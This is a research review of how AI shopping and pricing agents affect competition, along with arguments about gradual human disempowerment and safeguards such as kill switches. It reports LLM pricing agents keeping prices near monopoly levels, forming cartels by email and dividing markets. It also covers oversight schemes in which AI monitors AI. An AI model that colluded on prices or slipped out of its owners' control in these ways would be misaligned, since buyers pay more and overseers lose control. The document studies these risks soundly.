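Affonso's simulation has one platform, six sellers and one AI shopping agent. The platform chooses how much its ranking depends on sellers' bids rather than quality, which products get badges, and whether to display a decoy that makes another product look good. Each seller chooses how much to bid and how aggressively to tailor its description to the agent. The platform and sellers use Q-learning, a method that estimates the reward from each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate.

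The agent doesn't learn. It gives each product a score,

U = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bias,

where the bias term adds points for a good position, a badge, a tailored description or a decoy, and subtracts some for a "Sponsored" label. Products with higher scores are more likely to be chosen. Affonso ran 100 trials of 20,000 rounds each and measured consumer surplus, defined here as the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

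| Who adapts | Change in consumer surplus |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody, and the platform ranks by quality | Baseline |
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Platform and sellers | −37.1% |

Adding the two separate effects gives a predicted loss of 17.4%, less than half the actual loss. When only the sellers adapted, buyers benefited, because better products earned more per sale and their sellers could put more effort into descriptions. When the platform gave weight to bids, the seller of a poor product could buy a good position. The worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%.

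The simulation's weakest assumption is that quality and price barely affect the agent's choice. With the prices used, the best product scores only 0.054 points more than the worst before the bias term, which raises its odds of being chosen by less than 6%. Being listed first instead of fourth adds 1.30 points, which multiplies the odds by 3.7. Affonso based the position effect on ACES, but most of the agents in ACES also reliably found a product that was 10% cheaper than seven otherwise identical ones. No language model made any choices in the simulation.

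The result depends on this assumption. When Affonso used an agent that judged only quality and price, the extra harm from the platform and sellers adapting together fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7. Real agents are somewhere in between. They notice price differences, but in the CAVEAT tests described earlier, ordinary sales techniques usually kept them from buying the best product.

Two details of the set-up also make the size of the harm doubtful. A formula fixes every price, so a seller can't win customers by charging less. In the platform-only condition, the sellers never bid, so under the paper's payoff formula the platform earns nothing, no matter what it does, and has nothing to learn from. This makes the 27% figure hard to interpret.

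A further test fixed the ranking rule and let only the sellers adapt. Their adaptation left buyers 7% to 9% better off when bids had a weight of up to 0.67 in the ranking, and 69% worse off when bids alone determined it. Affonso describes this as a switch, but didn't test any weight between 0.67 and 1. If real markets behave similarly, requiring rankings to give some weight to quality might prevent much of the harm without banning paid placement.

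### Selling agents that keep prices high

Sellers can also use AI agents to set prices. In Andon Labs' simulations, agents formed cartels by emailing one another. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that prices can rise even when the agents have no way to communicate.

Their main experiment has two sellers of similar products and lasts 300 rounds. In each round, an agent running on GPT-4 sees its cost, both sellers' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous round, then sets a price. Its instructions are to maximise long-run profit. They don't suggest cooperating or avoiding price wars, or reveal that the competitor is also a machine.

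In this market, the competitive price is 1.47 times cost. At that price, neither seller could gain in a single round by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge 1.92 times cost. GPT-4 agents charged more than the competitive price under both sets of instructions tested. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the agents' average price was 1.79 times cost. For headphones that cost the shop $80, the price would be about $118 under competition, $154 under a monopoly and $143 with two GPT-5.2 agents.

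Small changes to the instructions had large effects on prices and profits. GPT-4 agents charged an average of 1.69 times cost when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. They charged considerably more, and earned close to monopoly profits, when the instructions instead repeated that they should protect profitability. A shop owner could choose the second wording without intending to fix prices.

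High prices can last without an agreement if each seller expects a price cut to start a price war. Suppose two shops each sell 50 pairs a week at $143 and each make a profit of $3,150 a week. One cuts its price to $138, sells 90 pairs and makes $5,220. The other retaliates, both end up at $118, and each makes $1,900 a week. The first shop gained $2,070 once but now makes $1,250 less each week than before, so after two weeks of the price war it is worse off than if it had left its price alone.

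The agents' notes contained reasoning about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues restarted the runs from earlier points, with an agent's notes replaced by a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices.

The effect is weaker when sellers differ or there are many of them. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments with open models, mainly versions of DeepSeek-R1.

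| Selling agents | Prices above the competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| Two, both focused on long-run profit | 22% |
| One focused on the long run and one on the short run | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to competitors' past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| Three alike | 36% |
| Four alike | 11% |
| Five alike | 3% |

Surprisingly, prices were higher with three sellers than with two, though three took longer to settle on a price. With five sellers, the high prices didn't last. If this holds outside the laboratory, the danger is greatest where few firms compete, such as on a route with two airlines. A difference in ability between the models didn't protect buyers, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

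Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that prices also depend on how sellers set up their agents. They used a harsher market in which the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every sale. Agents that set a new price each round, using a full record of past prices, could still keep prices high. Agents that received a summary and updated their pricing plan once every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. Updating less often also costs less because it uses the model less, so sellers of low-value goods may choose this setup despite the lower prices.

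When the two kinds of agent competed, one sometimes kept its price high while the other learned to charge slightly less and take the sales. Both prices could stay above cost despite this undercutting. A regulator that read only the agents' instructions could therefore miss the problem.

Selling agents can also avoid competing by specialising. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several goods to produce, and they divided the market between them. Each good then had less competition, even though the number of companies hadn't changed.

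Evidence from real markets is scarcer and involves simpler software. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which Assad and colleagues found that pricing algorithms raised margins only when all local competitors used them. That fits the laboratory finding that high prices are easier to sustain when sellers are alike.

None of the main pricing experiments had AI buyers, which could either strengthen or weaken price competition. Agents that check every shop make a price cut more profitable, because the cheaper seller wins more customers. But if software can easily read prices, competitors can match the cut within minutes, which leaves little time to profit from it.

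### Why agents might make markets more competitive

The case for optimism starts with how little people search. Suppose 20 shops sell the same headphones at prices spread evenly between $119 and $159. Someone who checks n of them at random can expect the lowest price they find to be about

119 + 40/(n + 1) dollars.

A buyer who checks three shops would pay $129, compared with about $121 after checking all 20. An agent that checks every shop would save this buyer about $8. If enough people used one, the expensive shops would have to cut their prices or lose their customers.

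If every agent found the $119 shop, that shop would make all the sales and the index for shops would reach 10,000. Buyers would pay the lowest price in the market. They would be worse off only if the shop could later charge more without losing them, which is difficult when their agents check the other 19 shops every time. High concentration is therefore a reason to look more closely at a market, but it doesn't prove harm. Hadfield and Koh similarly note that large firms don't necessarily have the power to raise prices.

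Shahidi and colleagues expect the clearest gains where companies profit from customers' mistakes. For example, many people choose a phone contract that doesn't suit their usage and pay more than they need to. An agent that knew the customer's usage could pick a better plan. If agents consistently chose better products, manufacturers would also have more reason to improve them and less reason to spend money on persuasion. In the car rental simulation described earlier, renters with assistants still saved money after sellers changed their prices and fees, though less than before.

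Small sellers could gain from easier communication. Rothschild and colleagues point out that platforms such as Amazon charge fees for bringing buyers and sellers together, which they do partly by making everyone use the same formats. A workshop that adjusts headphones to fit around a customer's glasses may be unable to describe that service in a standard listing, but it could explain it to an agent. If agents could deal with such businesses directly, the platforms would lose some of their power and would have to compete harder because switching would be easy.

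Rothschild and colleagues don't expect platforms to disappear, because platforms also check sellers and settle disputes. They think the benefits depend on whether agents can deal with anyone, as web browsers can, or only with businesses their provider admits. An open system would need companies and governments to agree on standards for finding and trusting one another's agents.

Even agents' mistakes can lower prices. Hadfield and Koh describe theoretical work in which agents' choices differ from what people want in a way that shifts demand in buyers' favour. Suppose agents give more weight to price than their users do, and a seller responds by cutting its headphones from $145 to $125. A hundred buyers save $2,000 between them. If ten of them end up with a different pair that is worth $60 less to them, they lose $600. The buyers as a group are still $1,400 better off, although those ten are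 worse off.

Shahidi and colleagues recall that many economists were similarly optimistic about the internet. They expected it to eliminate price differences between sellers, which largely didn't happen. When products differ, better search can even raise prices, because a buyer whose agent has found a perfect fit is less likely to switch to another product to save $10. Sellers may also make their prices harder to compare, or charge buyers more when their agents reveal how much the buyers want something.

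Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, show another way better recommendations could fail to lower prices. Their model has three products of high, middle and low quality. A platform sells two of them, and the AI can also recommend the third. The maker of the middle product could cut its price to attract more buyers, but would then earn less from buyers who would have paid full price.

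Suppose a seller has 60 customers who would pay $140 a pair, and 30 more who would buy at $110. If each pair costs $60 to make, the seller earns $4,800 at $140 and $4,500 at $110. It therefore keeps the price at $140, so the cheaper product faces less competition than the recommendations would suggest.

Guo and colleagues also compare an assistant that recommends two products with an agent that picks one for the buyer to approve. Either could leave buyers as a group better off than they would be without AI, depending on which products the platform sells. But the AI design that the platform prefers can leave both buyers and the platform worse off than the best arrangement without AI.

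All these benefits also require agents to search widely, but in the experiments described earlier, they often stopped at the first acceptable option. An agent that stops early does nothing for a small seller listed on page 60.

### What competition authorities have done

Authorities in several countries took up the subject in 2026, mostly through reports and warnings rather than cases about shopping agents. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, published its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* on competition among AI agents. According to Clubic's *L'Autorité de la concurrence pointe la mainmise d'OpenAI, Anthropic et Google* (2026), the authority warned that those three companies control more than 84% of the sector and that shopping through agents carries risks. Even if the three split the 84% equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration would be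 at least 2,350. But the 84% figure covers AI agents in general, not just shopping agents. Meta, which isn't one of the three, leads Forter's ranking of shopping agents, and Anthropic doesn't appear in it.

Germany's Bundeskartellamt is examining how AI agents affect competition. Nicolas (2026), in *KI als Einkaufsberater*, reports that the agency has warned of new dependencies and deliberate steering of demand.

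The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has looked at both buying and selling agents. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) explains that consumer protection law applies to what a company's agent does just as it applies to what its staff do. The authority has also published a discussion paper on competition, which according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI and Consumer Markets* covers providers that favour their own services, agents that steer users, and agents that coordinate prices without any agreement between the people who run them. Greenberg Traurig considers the legal risks from collusion and self-preference high, but expects no immediate enforcement over market structure. The page for *Agentic AI and consumers* notes that on October 30 the authority and three other UK regulators issued a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal agents.

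In the US, the Justice Department has focused on pricing software. Fish and colleagues quote a May 2026 speech in which Daniel Glad, an official in its antitrust division, told companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Keppo and colleagues connect their results on unequal data to the department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. That case targeted information sharing between competitors.

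Competition law is hard to apply to agents that reach high prices independently, because its main tool against cartels is a ban on agreements. Two shop owners who each tell an agent to maximise profit haven't agreed to anything. Authorities have a better chance of acting if the sellers share information or use the same supplier. Hadfield and Koh warn that a company could sell pricing agents that are good at keeping prices high together, so that its customers collude without contacting one another. Greenberg Traurig notes that the UK authority can already pursue "hub-and-spoke" arrangements, in which competitors coordinate through a company they all deal with.

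### What would decide between the two cases

Several measurements would help to show which way markets are going.

| What to measure | Sign of growing concentration | Sign of growing competition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What different assistants choose when given the same requests | Mostly the same products | Different products, for reasons buyers would accept |
| Small and new sellers' share of agent orders | Lower than their share of ordinary orders for similar goods | Higher |
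| The full price agents and people pay for the same item | Agents pay as much or more | Agents pay less, even after sellers have adapted |
| Fees and advertising charges per order | They rise as an assistant gains users | They stay low as assistants compete for sellers |
| How often users change assistants | Rarely, even when another finds better deals | Often, and they take their preferences with them |

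Comparisons between agent orders and ordinary orders would have to cover similar purchases. People have so far used agents for flights and fairly expensive goods, so comparing all orders would mostly show differences in what people were buying. The comparisons would also have to track prices for a year or more, because an assistant's provider may keep fees low until enough buyers depend on the assistant.

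Assistant providers and payment companies hold most of the data on orders, but an outsider could already measure how much assistants' choices overlap. A regulator could send the same thousand shopping requests to each major assistant every month, without completing the purchases, and calculate the index from the answers. The monthly results would also show whether a model update had moved a large share of sales from one company to another.

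## Could delegating economic decisions cost people control of the economy?

A person who buys headphones through an agent gives up very little control and can go back to shopping for themselves the next day. People would lose control of the whole economy only if AI did most of the work as well as most of the buying, and they could not reverse the change. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen through many small steps that each look sensible. Under their hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over society as AI replaces them in economic and political roles.

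### The argument

Kulveit and colleagues apply the argument to culture and government too, but its economic part comes down to four premises:

1. People influence what the economy produces by spending and by working. Companies make what sells, and they need workers to make it.
2. AI could take over both roles, doing the work and deciding what households and companies buy.
3. Competition penalises those who delegate less. A company whose staff check every decision will be slower than competitors whose staff don't.
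4. People's influence can therefore erode without any AI rebelling. Every agent may do what its owner asked, while the economy as a whole responds less and less to what people want.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. (The figures overlap because the first describes how output is used and the second describes who gets paid for it.) Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it mostly because they want to earn a living, and the customer can afford it because they earn a living too. This system serves people without anyone having to plan it that way, because it depends on them as both workers and customers.

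Purchasing agents mainly affect the spending side. An agent that chooses badly reduces the influence of its user's money, but not the amount. Suppose 100,000 people need headphones that are comfortable with glasses. If their agents ask about glasses, the few companies that make such headphones will get more orders. If the agents buy everyone the same popular pair, manufacturers will learn about the problem only from returns.

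People would lose their income only if AI also replaced their labour. Without wages they would have less to spend, however well their agents chose. The premises about government also depend on AI replacing labour. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would need its citizens less and so have less reason to listen to them, as happens in some states that live on oil revenue. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, makes the same comparison. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so citizens can keep their influence when their state's source of revenue changes.

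The competition premise fits companies much better than households. Suppose two shops each spend $10 million a year on stock and make a profit of $200,000. One lets an agent negotiate with every supplier, pays 3% less and saves $300,000. If it passes the whole saving on to its customers, its profit stays at $200,000, but the other shop loses $100,000 a year if it matches those prices. A person who chooses their own headphones may overpay, but they won't go out of business. People come under similar pressure only when they compete with other people's agents for something scarce, such as a flat.

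The agent also has to be good at the job, and Claude lost money when Anthropic first put it in charge of a shop. If agents become good enough, they may replace people suddenly. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms that use people, machines or both. In the model, mixed firms gradually reduce their human share as AI improves. But if firms are already either all human or all machine, a small improvement can make the machine firms cheaper and suddenly drive the human ones out of business.

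### A person, a firm and a society

People could lose control over their own spending, companies over what they have agreed to pay, and societies over the combined effect of everyone's agents. Some of these losses would be much easier to reverse than others.

People can let an agent choose what to buy without losing control of their spending. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how people use AI models in practice, distinguishes deferring to an AI from being disempowered by it. Someone who doesn't care which toilet paper they use gives up nothing by letting an agent pick it, but they do lose something if the agent's choices stop matching what they value and they don't notice. Even then, they can cancel the agent's access to their card in a minute.

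A company has more trouble regaining control because its agents can commit it to future payments. Suppose it runs 30 agents, each allowed to sign one-year contracts of up to $50,000 without asking. If each signs ten, the company could owe up to $15 million. It would still have to honour those contracts after switching off the agents.

Companies mostly limit their agents' autonomy, at least in finance. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports a survey of UK financial firms published in October. Of the firms that completed it, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

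Society's control is the hardest to recover because nobody is in charge of the whole system. According to Business Quarter, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in November 2026 that many agents responding to similar information could speed up movements of deposits and investments, even if each agent worked as intended. The committee thinks the most important financial functions still make limited use of agents. But much simpler software has already shown how such chain reactions work.

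### The stock market crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by about 9%, mostly within minutes, and then recovered much of the loss. The episode lasted about 36 minutes.

Chilton (2010) recalls in *Crash Cart* that markets were already nervous about bad economic news from Europe, and sellers were struggling to find buyers. Then an asset manager used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth over $4 billion. The value of an E-Mini follows the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

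High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells in fractions of a second, were soon selling as well. Between 2:41 and 2:44, the contracts lost about 3% of their value. Other traders bought the cheap contracts and sold shares, so share prices fell too. High-frequency traders then mostly passed the same contracts back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official report, which found that in 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings.

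This activity could cause a program that set its pace by volume to sell too fast. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program's target for the next minute would be 4,500. If fast traders doubled the volume by trading with each other, its target would rise to 9,000, although no new buyers had arrived. The rule was a reasonable way to avoid swamping a normal market, but it relied on high volume as a sign of plenty of buyers.

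At 2:45:28, the exchange's automatic controls paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

CME Group (2010), which runs that exchange, objected to the focus on one seller, noting that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program ran. Chilton, a commissioner at one of the two regulators that investigated, also thought there was no single culprit. If they are right, inspecting each program separately might not have prevented the crash, because the danger came from how the programs reacted to one another and to a nervous market.

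Purchasing agents could set off a similar reaction in a shop. Suppose it has 1,000 tins of baby formula, and 10,000 households have told their agents to buy early if stock falls below 500. A delayed delivery and an ordinary busy morning reduce the stock to 490. Thousands of agents then order at once, and the shop runs out even though families are using no more formula than usual. This would be much slower and easier to contain than a stock market crash, because the shop can limit each customer to one tin and a person has time to step in before the parcels go out.

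EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned that agents may move deposits faster than banks can respond. Suppose 100,000 customers each have $20,000 in a bank, and their agents all find a rate 0.2 percentage points higher elsewhere. If the agents move the money, each customer gains $40 a year and the bank loses $2 billion in deposits, perhaps within minutes.

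Nobody knows how alike agents would behave in a real crisis. In laboratory experiments with classic investment games, language models followed the crowd less than people do, though instructions to maximise profit could lead them to follow it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites other work in which trading agents amplified herding. It also notes that the brokerage Robinhood had more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026. Central banks are simulating AI portfolio managers through BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), which was still under way in June.

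### How open should agents' markets be?

One way to contain such reactions is to keep markets where agents trade partly separate from the rest of the economy. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of markets where agents trade with one another a "sandbox economy". It classifies these economies by whether anyone designed them and by how permeable they are, meaning how much events inside and outside them can affect each other.

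| | Permeable | Impermeable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody designed it | Agents use ordinary money in ordinary shops | Practical obstacles happen to keep agents' trade separate |
| Someone designed it | Agents trade in their own market, with supervised exchange into ordinary money | Agents trade in a sealed market built for testing |

Tomašev and colleagues expect the undesigned, permeable kind of market by default, and today's purchasing agents fit that description. Muse, for example, pays ordinary shops with its users' money. A completely sealed market would be safe but useless, because nobody could use it to buy real goods such as headphones. The practical question is therefore how much exchange to allow and where.

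One proposal is to give agents their own currency. Suppose two people want the same holiday flat for the same week. Their agents bid in credits, and the agent that gives up the flat receives some of the other's credits, which it can use later for something its user wants more. If everyone starts with the same number of credits, rich users can't use their wealth to outbid poor ones. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may still bid better, and that people without agents would need another way to take part.

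A separate currency also allows limits on exchange. If a city lets agents convert at most $1 million of credits into dollars each day, a collapse in the credits' value can't take more than that from the city's budget in a day. But the limit protects only money. If agents use the credits to book charging points for delivery vans, a collapse could still leave the vans uncharged.

No single company can decide how open these markets are, because a provider that confined its agents to a separate market would probably lose users to one whose agents could shop anywhere. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend starting with supervised trials on limited tasks, such as managing electricity on a university campus or sharing out water in a farming district. These trials would reveal problems at a small scale, though a campus trial may not show what happens when millions of agents have strong reasons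 to exploit the rules.

### Agents with money of their own

In the earlier examples of agents that spend from a balance or run a small business, a person or company supplied the money and remained responsible for it. The agent could spend the money but didn't own it, much like an employee with a company card.

Whoever has the secret key to a digital currency wallet controls the money in it, so if software had the only copy of the key, its owner could be locked out. Tomašev and colleagues describe proposals for "decentralized autonomous machines", AI systems that would run physical assets such as energy grids or fleets of robots and settle their own payments. These machines are still mostly plans.

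Agents that support themselves are also speculative. Suppose an agent earns $50 a day and pays $30 for the computing it runs on. After a year it would have $7,300, which it could use to hire other agents or people, and it could keep running after its owner lost interest. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems may effectively come to own themselves. But the real businesses that Andon Labs' agents started have so far lost money. Even a profitable agent would need a server company and somebody willing to take its payments, and either could cut it off.

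*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that agents hold assets through legal entities called "A-corps", which would have human owners. This would give people harmed by an agent somebody to sue. The paper considers the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment, and replies that the returns from automation have to go somewhere. It adds that owners won't be inclined to let an agent spend their assets on its own aims. That is a good reason to expect resistance from owners who are paying attention, but it offers less protection when someone owns hundreds of A-corps and looks only at the total profit.

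### Owners still set the goals

Critics can object that agents work for somebody. If AI did all the work, its owners would receive the income and decide how to spend it, so the economy would still produce what people want.

But the people in control might be a much smaller group. Imagine 100 households whose combined income is 60% wages, split equally, and 40% returns on property and shares. Ten of the households own 80% of the property and shares. Those ten receive 38% of all income and the other 90 receive 62%. If wages fall to 10% of income and ownership stays the same, the ten receive 73% and the other 90 receive 27%. Companies would then have far less reason to make what most households want, even if every agent obeyed its owner perfectly.

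In this example, power moves from some people to other people, not to machines. A government could reverse much of that shift through taxes and payments to households. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people living on such payments would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. They also cite an essay by Beren Millidge on why owning capital may not preserve power. England's landed aristocracy was rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost its position to entrepreneurs. The comparison is limited because the aristocrats lost out to other people with wants of their own. For humanity as a whole to lose out in the same way, AI systems would have to accumulate wealth themselves, or owners would have to stop directing their wealth.

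Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but a shrinking share of the economy responds to them. Someone might have twice today's income while most new power stations and factories serve AI systems. Whether that is a serious loss depends partly on how much one values having a say in the economy, as opposed to having a good life.

### People already trust others with their money

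Savers hand their pensions to fund managers and seldom know which shares they own. Companies let brokers and purchasing departments spend millions. Society still functions with this kind of delegation, so it may be hard to see why delegating to software would be different.

Fund managers handle a narrow task under laws written for it, and they owe duties to their clients. No comparable body of law covers purchasing agents yet. Fund managers are also people, who spend their own wages and can refuse an instruction or report fraud. Replacing them with software would remove those checks, although people also steal, and software keeps better records.

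People could also delegate more decisions to AI agents than they do to pension managers. A saver who delegates their pension still decides where to live, what to eat and which job to take. An agent with a household budget could make many of the household's shopping decisions and, if it also negotiates rents and wages, many of its decisions about housing and work. People delegate far less than that today.

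### Delegation can be withdrawn

If agents serve people badly, people can stop using them. OpenAI dropped Instant Checkout after about five months, and the shops that had used it went on selling as before. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that dependence on AI doesn't necessarily lead to disempowerment, because people would lose their influence permanently only if they also lost every realistic means of getting it back.

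The main reply is that delegation may become harder to reverse each year. One reason is what Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment," in which people and companies stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. Suppose a company replaces its human buyers with agents. A year later, it could probably hire most of the buyers back. But after ten years, few young people may have learned the trade, and suppliers may change prices every minute and accept orders only from software. The company would still have the right to stop using its agents, but it couldn't keep its shelves stocked without them.

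It may also be costly for one business to stop using an agent, even if all businesses could easily stop together. In the example of the two shops, the one that gave up its agent would lose money while its competitor kept one. A rule that applied to both would remove that problem, but a shop in another country might not have to follow it.

This reply is plausible, but purchasing agents are too new to provide much evidence for it. The research on approval fatigue shows that people pay less attention after many requests, not that they forget how to judge a purchase. Most people also shop throughout their lives, which keeps them in practice. The risk seems greater for specialised work, such as negotiating freight contracts, where a few thousand people may hold most of the knowledge.

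*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises another objection, that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, agents might take over routine buying and leave most other work to people. It would be unwise to count on a stall, though, because AI capabilities are accelerating, according to Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden's speech *Agents of change* (2026). But even if agents can do almost everything, laws and customers' preferences may keep them out of some roles.

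### How well would the safeguards work?

Circuit breakers, which automatically pause a market when something looks wrong, have the best record. Breeden suggests that central banks explore similar controls or "kill switches" for markets that use AI agents. Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, called for an AI kill switch in September 2026 (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

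The 2010 pause worked so quickly because E-Mini contracts trade on a single exchange. Adrian (2026) warns that such tools may be less effective in private or fragmented markets, and online shopping is very fragmented. Payment systems may be the nearest equivalent to an exchange. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (Denton, 2025) describes them as reversible chokepoints for monitoring and controlling agents. A card network could stop accepting agents' payment tokens for an hour while people kept making their own payments. It couldn't stop agents that pay in stablecoins, and a pause would hurt people who rely on an agent to buy food or medicine. Pausing orders for one product, such as baby formula, would do less harm than pausing everything.

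Registration would make it possible to find the person or company behind an agent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that issuers sign digital credentials for agents and revoke them after misconduct, and that governments might even ban transactions with unregistered agents. Banks have an immediate use for registration. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports Barr's concern that a bank may be unable to confirm whether a customer authorised an agent trying to use their account. But registration wouldn't have prevented the run on baby formula, because every agent involved could have been registered and honest.

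Limiting each agent's money reduces the damage it can do alone, but doesn't limit the damage agents can do together. A million agents with $150 each can still place $150 million of orders for the same product. To limit that, a regulator would have to cap what all of a provider's agents can spend in an hour, or make the provider hold money in reserve. If the reserve had to be 5% of what its agents could commit, a provider whose agents could commit $2 billion would need $100 million, which would give it a reason to set lower limits. The reserve would also help to compensate people after a mistake. Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI ownership of assets, which would address agents that keep running after their owners lose interest in them.

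Reserving some decisions for people is the most direct way to keep them in control, but it can't cover every decision. Breeden considers a human in the loop for every agent action unrealistic, and The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes international guidance moving towards the same view. Tomašev and colleagues propose three levels of oversight: AI overseers watch all transactions, automated systems freeze suspicious ones, and people judge only the hardest cases. This saves human attention, but people see only the cases the software passes to them, and overseers built on the same model as the agents may miss the same problems.

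It makes more sense for people to keep the decisions that are rare, large and hard to undo. A company could require a person to approve any borrowing, any contract longer than a year and any increase in an agent's own limits. It could also have staff handle a small share of its purchasing themselves, so that somebody still knows how. This practice costs money every year and pays off only if the agents fail, so a company under pressure from competitors is likely to cut it.

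Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get round a rule the more profit it costs them, and countries that adopt it may fall behind those that don't. They also want better measurements, including of how much AI systems spend without supervision. Payment companies could start now by reporting the purchasing agents' orders that a person approved separately from those that nobody did. Forter's published figures combine the two.
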